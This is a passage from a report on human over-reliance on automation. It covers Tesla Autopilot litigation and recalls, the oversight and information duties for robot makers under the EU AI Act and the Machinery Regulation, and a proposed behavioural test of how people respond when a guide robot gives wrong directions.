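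By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That rate is high for a recall, but it doesn't show how the update changed drivers' behaviour. NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a conclusion on whether the recall worked.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Full Self-Driving, moving it closer to a possible recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* (2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more fatal crashes in federal filings, as described in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The government had redacted parts of these records, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge what the drivers or the cars did wrong.

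### Who is to blame when a driver over-relies?

A 2019 crash in the Florida Keys has become the main court test of over-reliance on partial driving automation. A driver using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killing a 22-year-old woman and badly injuring her boyfriend.

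In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a bystander's death in a Model S crash. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

Tesla has appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supports the company, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless behaviour (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to reduce the punitive damages, which they say discourage useful innovation. The appeal was still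 pending in November 2026.

Tesla has a reasonable point about the driver. People also reach for their phones in cars with no automation, and someone who takes his eyes off the road at that speed neglects a duty every driver knows about. Unlike the test-track drivers who crashed while watching the object, he was looking away. But a driver may be more willing to reach for a phone if he thinks the car will stop by itself, and Tesla could have prevented Autopilot from working on that road. The jury evidently thought the driver could be mostly to blame and Tesla still partly responsible.

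The name may have contributed too. CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers, reported in 2024 that NHTSA was concerned that the name "Autopilot" might mislead owners about what the system can do. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the family in the Florida case argue the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety. The verdict doesn't show how much of the driver's mistake was due to the name. Researchers could measure the name's effect by giving drivers the same system under different names, much as Spain and Bliss described one detection aid as either advanced or obsolete.

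### What carries over to other robots

The most useful lesson for other robots is that a person may watch a machine closely and still not intervene. A nurse might see a hospital robot heading for a patient's drip stand and wait for it to turn, because it has always turned before. Designers should therefore test supervision by having the robot fail to act and recording whether people step in. They could also give people more time to intervene, since a robot moving at one metre per second covers only three metres in the three seconds the test-track drivers had, and it can usually stop almost at once.

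Drivers mostly over-rely by doing nothing, which is an error of omission, while people who follow a guide robot past a safe exit make an error of commission. Reminders to pay attention are meant for errors of omission. An evacuee may already be paying close attention to the robot, and a reminder to watch it could make things worse.

Driver monitoring also depends on conditions that many robots lack. A driver sits in one place, facing a camera, and uses the same car regularly, whereas visitors to a building move around, block one another from view and may use its guide robot only once. A lockout makes sense for drivers because they can still drive the car themselves, but a robot that stopped guiding an inattentive visitor during a fire might leave them with no help. A lockout would suit a warehouse or hospital better, where the same trained staff work with a robot every day and can do the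 job without it.

Drivers have passed a test and accepted a legal duty to supervise the automation. Someone who meets a robot in a hallway has done neither, so the robot's maker has a weaker case for blaming that person for following it. Even a legal duty and a half-hour class didn't stop drivers from forming a false expectation within 30 minutes.

Limits on where a machine operates transfer more easily to robots, since they don't depend on who is using the machine. A guide robot could decline to give directions in smoke if its maker hadn't tested it in those conditions, and point people to the marked exits instead.

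Victor and colleagues conclude that makers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver, or make it unmistakable that the driver has to stay in charge. Tesla is now also trying the first approach. In September 2026, it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how the company had certified that the cars meet safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A Cybercab has no driver who might fail to take over, or who could steer it around a garbage bag, so its passengers depend entirely on the car's reliability and on how well Tesla has tested it.

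## What do laws and standards require of robot makers?

A company that sells a guide robot in the European Union has to comply mainly with two general laws: the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the Machinery Regulation, which covers the safety of machines with moving parts. As of December 2026, most of the duties that relate to over-trust have not yet taken effect. Cars have their own safety rules.

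| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses on a fixed list |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, and matching rules for machinery |

### Information and oversight under the AI Act

Two of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems concern over-trust. The first is the duty to provide information under Article 13, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* reproduces in full. Makers must state in the instructions how accurate the system was in testing and which known or foreseeable circumstances could change that. They must also describe foreseeable misuse that could endanger people. If a robot often went wrong in smoke, its maker would have to say so in the instructions.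 But the instructions go to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. Article 13 doesn't require anyone to pass them on to the hospital's visitors.

Makers' second duty, under the European Commission's *Article 14*, is to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence.

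In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of that last requirement. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and they found nothing in its legislative history to explain why. They also argue that the Act's division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of the bias. For example, a maker designs the display, but a hospital sets the workload of the person watching it.

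Awareness is also a weak remedy. The test-track drivers who took a half-hour class on their car's limits crashed about as often as those who only read a manual. Article 14 concerns the overseer's awareness, but other people may rely on the robot too. A nurse at a control desk may understand automation bias while a visitor two floors below follows the robot to the wrong stairs.

### When a robot counts as high-risk

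The Act classes some AI systems as high-risk because of how they are used. Its list of such uses includes emotion recognition but not guiding visitors. A guide robot that reads people's faces for signs of fear, perhaps to estimate their trust, might therefore be high-risk even if a simpler guide robot isn't.

The more usual route for robots has two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

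The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies an AI system as a safety component if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Wrong outputs count as failures, as long as the danger is more than theoretical. Sales material can show the maker's intention, so a company that advertises an "Emergency Guide Robot" has probably given it a safety function. The draft's examples of safety components include software that detects collisions, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* in the newsletter datalawgy.

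These guidelines came out in May 2026, before lawmakers amended the Act. The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Systems on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

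The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The biggest change for robots was that Articles 13 and 14 will not apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, although they will still apply directly to high-risk AI in medical devices. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Articles 13 and 14, as well as the duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. They need not reflect Article 26, which covers the organisations that use high-risk systems. A hospital with a high-risk robot may therefore have no duty under the AI Act to choose and train the people who oversee it.

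### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces a 2006 directive that remains in force until 20 January 2027. It has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The phrase seems to describe robots that keep learning after they are sold, and Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that it may also cover trained models whose parameters no longer change. Intertek certifies products, so it has a commercial interest in a broad reading, but a narrow one would exclude many robots that run on neural networks.

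Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must respond to people appropriately, in words or gestures. It must also communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why".

A robot can explain its plan without indicating how reliable it is. "I'm taking you to the north stairs because I know the closest exit" would seem to satisfy the rule. In Nayyar and colleagues' simulated evacuation, many more people followed the robot when it made a claim like that, so a robot could comply with the rule and make over-trust worse. The rule also requires explanations only for operators, meaning people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, and a visitor following a robot probably isn't one.

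Some other requirements are more helpful. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not take it beyond its defined task and movement space, which helps keep a robot to the conditions its maker has tested. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety decisions and keep them for a year, though only for authorities checking that the machine complies. Makers must also minimise strain on operators by avoiding monitoring that needs long concentration, which partial driving automation requires of drivers.

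The regulation also requires a maker to first remove hazards through design, then add protection against those that remain, and only then inform users about what is left. A warning label such as "This robot can make mistakes" is therefore a last resort. Makers must also allow for misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". After the experiments at Georgia Tech and UC Merced, a maker would find it hard to argue that nobody could have predicted that people would follow a faulty robot.

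### Robot standards

Standards are voluntary, but if a product meets a standard that the EU has formally recognised for a law, its maker can presume that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. Most robot standards deal with physical hazards.

| Standard | Covers | Addresses misplaced trust? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their workplaces | No |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots, with a revision for service robots | Only through the robot's own errors |
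| ISO 25785-1, in development | Industrial robots that balance actively, including humanoids | No, its focus is stability |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Indirectly |
| BS 8611, revised in 2023 | Ethical hazards of robots | Yes, as guidance |

ISO 10218 covers matters such as speed, stopping and how hard a robot may press against a person. The humanoid project also has to deal with the risk that cutting the power to a balancing robot can make it fall on someone. A guide robot could pass tests for all these physical hazards and still lead people to the wrong exit.

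ISO 13482 is more relevant to that case because the hazards it covers include navigation errors and wrong decisions by the robot. Fewer errors would reduce the harm from over-trust, but a maker can address those hazards without finding out whether people would notice an error and stop following the robot.

IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency for several groups, including users and bystanders. For users, the levels range from a manual, through explanations on request, to continuous explanations suited to the person. A higher level isn't necessarily safer. BS 8611 comes closest to addressing over-trust because it lists hazards such as deception and anthropomorphism for designers to consider, but it is only a guide, so makers don't have to follow it.

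### A hospital robot leads a visitor the wrong way

Suppose a hospital buys a guide robot in late 2028. During a fire, the robot leads a visitor past a marked exit to a staircase that builders have blocked, and she breathes in smoke. The maker's duties depend heavily on how it sold the robot.

| Duty | Sold for finding wards | Sold as an emergency guide |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks, including foreseeable misuse | Yes | Yes |
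| Tell the visitor that it is an AI system | Yes, unless obvious | Unclear |
| Tell the visitor what it plans to do and why | Probably not | Probably not |
| Have an outside body assess the route-finding software | Probably not | Probably, if it uses machine learning |
| Tell the hospital how accurate its directions are, under the new AI rules | Probably not | Probably |
| Let staff oversee its directions, under the new AI rules | Probably not | Probably |
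| Tell the visitor how reliable it is | No | No |

The duty to disclose that a system is AI wouldn't have helped the visitor, who presumably knew she was following a machine. The European Commission confirms that the duty has applied since August 2026, and *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the exception for obvious cases as limited. The duty may not cover the emergency guide, because the Act applies only a few of its articles to high-risk machinery, and the disclosure article isn't one of them.

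The general duty to assess risks is more useful. In the regulation's preamble, the European Union tells makers to remember that consumers lack a professional's knowledge of machinery, including when a machine is normally used to provide them with a service. The visitor was such a consumer. Her robot's maker should have expected people to keep following it after the alarm sounded, even if it was sold only for finding wards. The maker could have designed the robot to stop giving routes when the alarm sounded and direct people to the marked exits.

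The maker might reply that the fire, not the machine, injured her, and a regulator could reasonably answer that the robot took her to the smoke. The regulation's wording doesn't settle which is right, because it defines a hazard broadly, as any potential source of injury, but defines the danger zone as an area within or around the machine.

If the maker sold the robot only to help visitors find wards, it would probably not be high-risk, even though a wrong direction can endanger someone. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of machine-learning software only where it ensures a safety function, so the robot would not meet the second condition for high-risk status. If the same robot used machine learning to avoid collisions, an outside body would have to assess that software but not the rest of the robot, including whether it might lead a visitor into smoke.

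A maker can therefore reduce its duties by making modest claims about its robot. This would be welcome if visitors heard those claims, but they don't see the brochure, only a robot that looks confident as it moves through the building.

Separate rules cover the visitor's claim for compensation. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules, which treat software as a product. National fire-safety law would also govern the hospital's evacuation plan.

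### Testing what people do when the robot is wrong

None of these laws and standards appears to require makers to test how people behave when a robot is wrong. Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest, because it is hard to show that people can oversee a system "effectively" without watching them try, but it sets no test method or pass mark. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to let users test safety functions where applicable, but those tests check the machine rather than how people respond to it.

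The 2026 amendment allows EU countries to let makers test high-risk machinery in real-world conditions, following an agreed plan, to check it against requirements that include Article 14. It also requires the Commission to ask standards bodies to help makers meet the AI Act and product safety laws together. The resulting standards could include a behavioural test.

Such a test would need at least three groups in the same simulated emergency. One would have no robot, one would have a robot that gives correct directions, and one would have a robot that gives wrong directions while a safe exit is visible. Researchers would record which exit each person took and whether any warning came before they passed the safe exit.

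Suppose 80% of people reach safety without the robot, 96% do when it is right and 45% do when it is wrong. If its reliability is *r*, the share of people who reach safety with the robot is

96*r* + 45(1 − *r*)

This exceeds 80 when *r* is above about 0.69. In clear air, where the robot is right 95% of the time, about 93% of people would reach safety. In smoke, where it is right 60% of the time, only about 76% would, so the hospital would do better without the robot in those conditions. The maker could then fix the robot's directions in smoke, change its signals so that more people notice when it is wrong, or stop it from guiding people in smoke.

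With 100 people in each group, chance alone could move the 45% figure by about ten points either way. The break-even reliability could therefore be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.74, and a cautious regulator would use 0.74.

### Who should pay for the tests?

Makers can object that tests on people are slow and expensive, that small companies can least afford them, and that every software update might require another round. Lawmakers have already accepted a similar argument about the AI Act in general. In the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they call the compliance burden "heavier than expected" and attribute this partly to late standards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that no longer applying the Act directly to machinery should, in principle, spare manufacturers a separate assessment under it.

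The cost per robot of a behavioural test depends on how many robots the company sells. If a test has 300 participants and costs €150 for each, the total is €45,000. That is €45 per robot for a company that sells 1,000, but €4,500 for one that sells ten. Small makers could share results for robots with the same body, voice and signals. They could also run the test in virtual reality, which is cheaper than staging a fire emergency.

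Updates may also cost less than makers fear. If an update improves only the robot's navigation, the maker can put the robot's new reliability into the same formula and reuse the earlier results on how people behave. The maker would need to test new participants if the update changed the robot's voice, appearance or warnings, since those can change how many people follow the robot.

A test of this kind would be excessive for a robot vacuum cleaner. It is much easier to justify for a robot that directs people during a fire or hands out medicine, because without the test, people could be hurt by following bad advice before anyone learned how people react to it.
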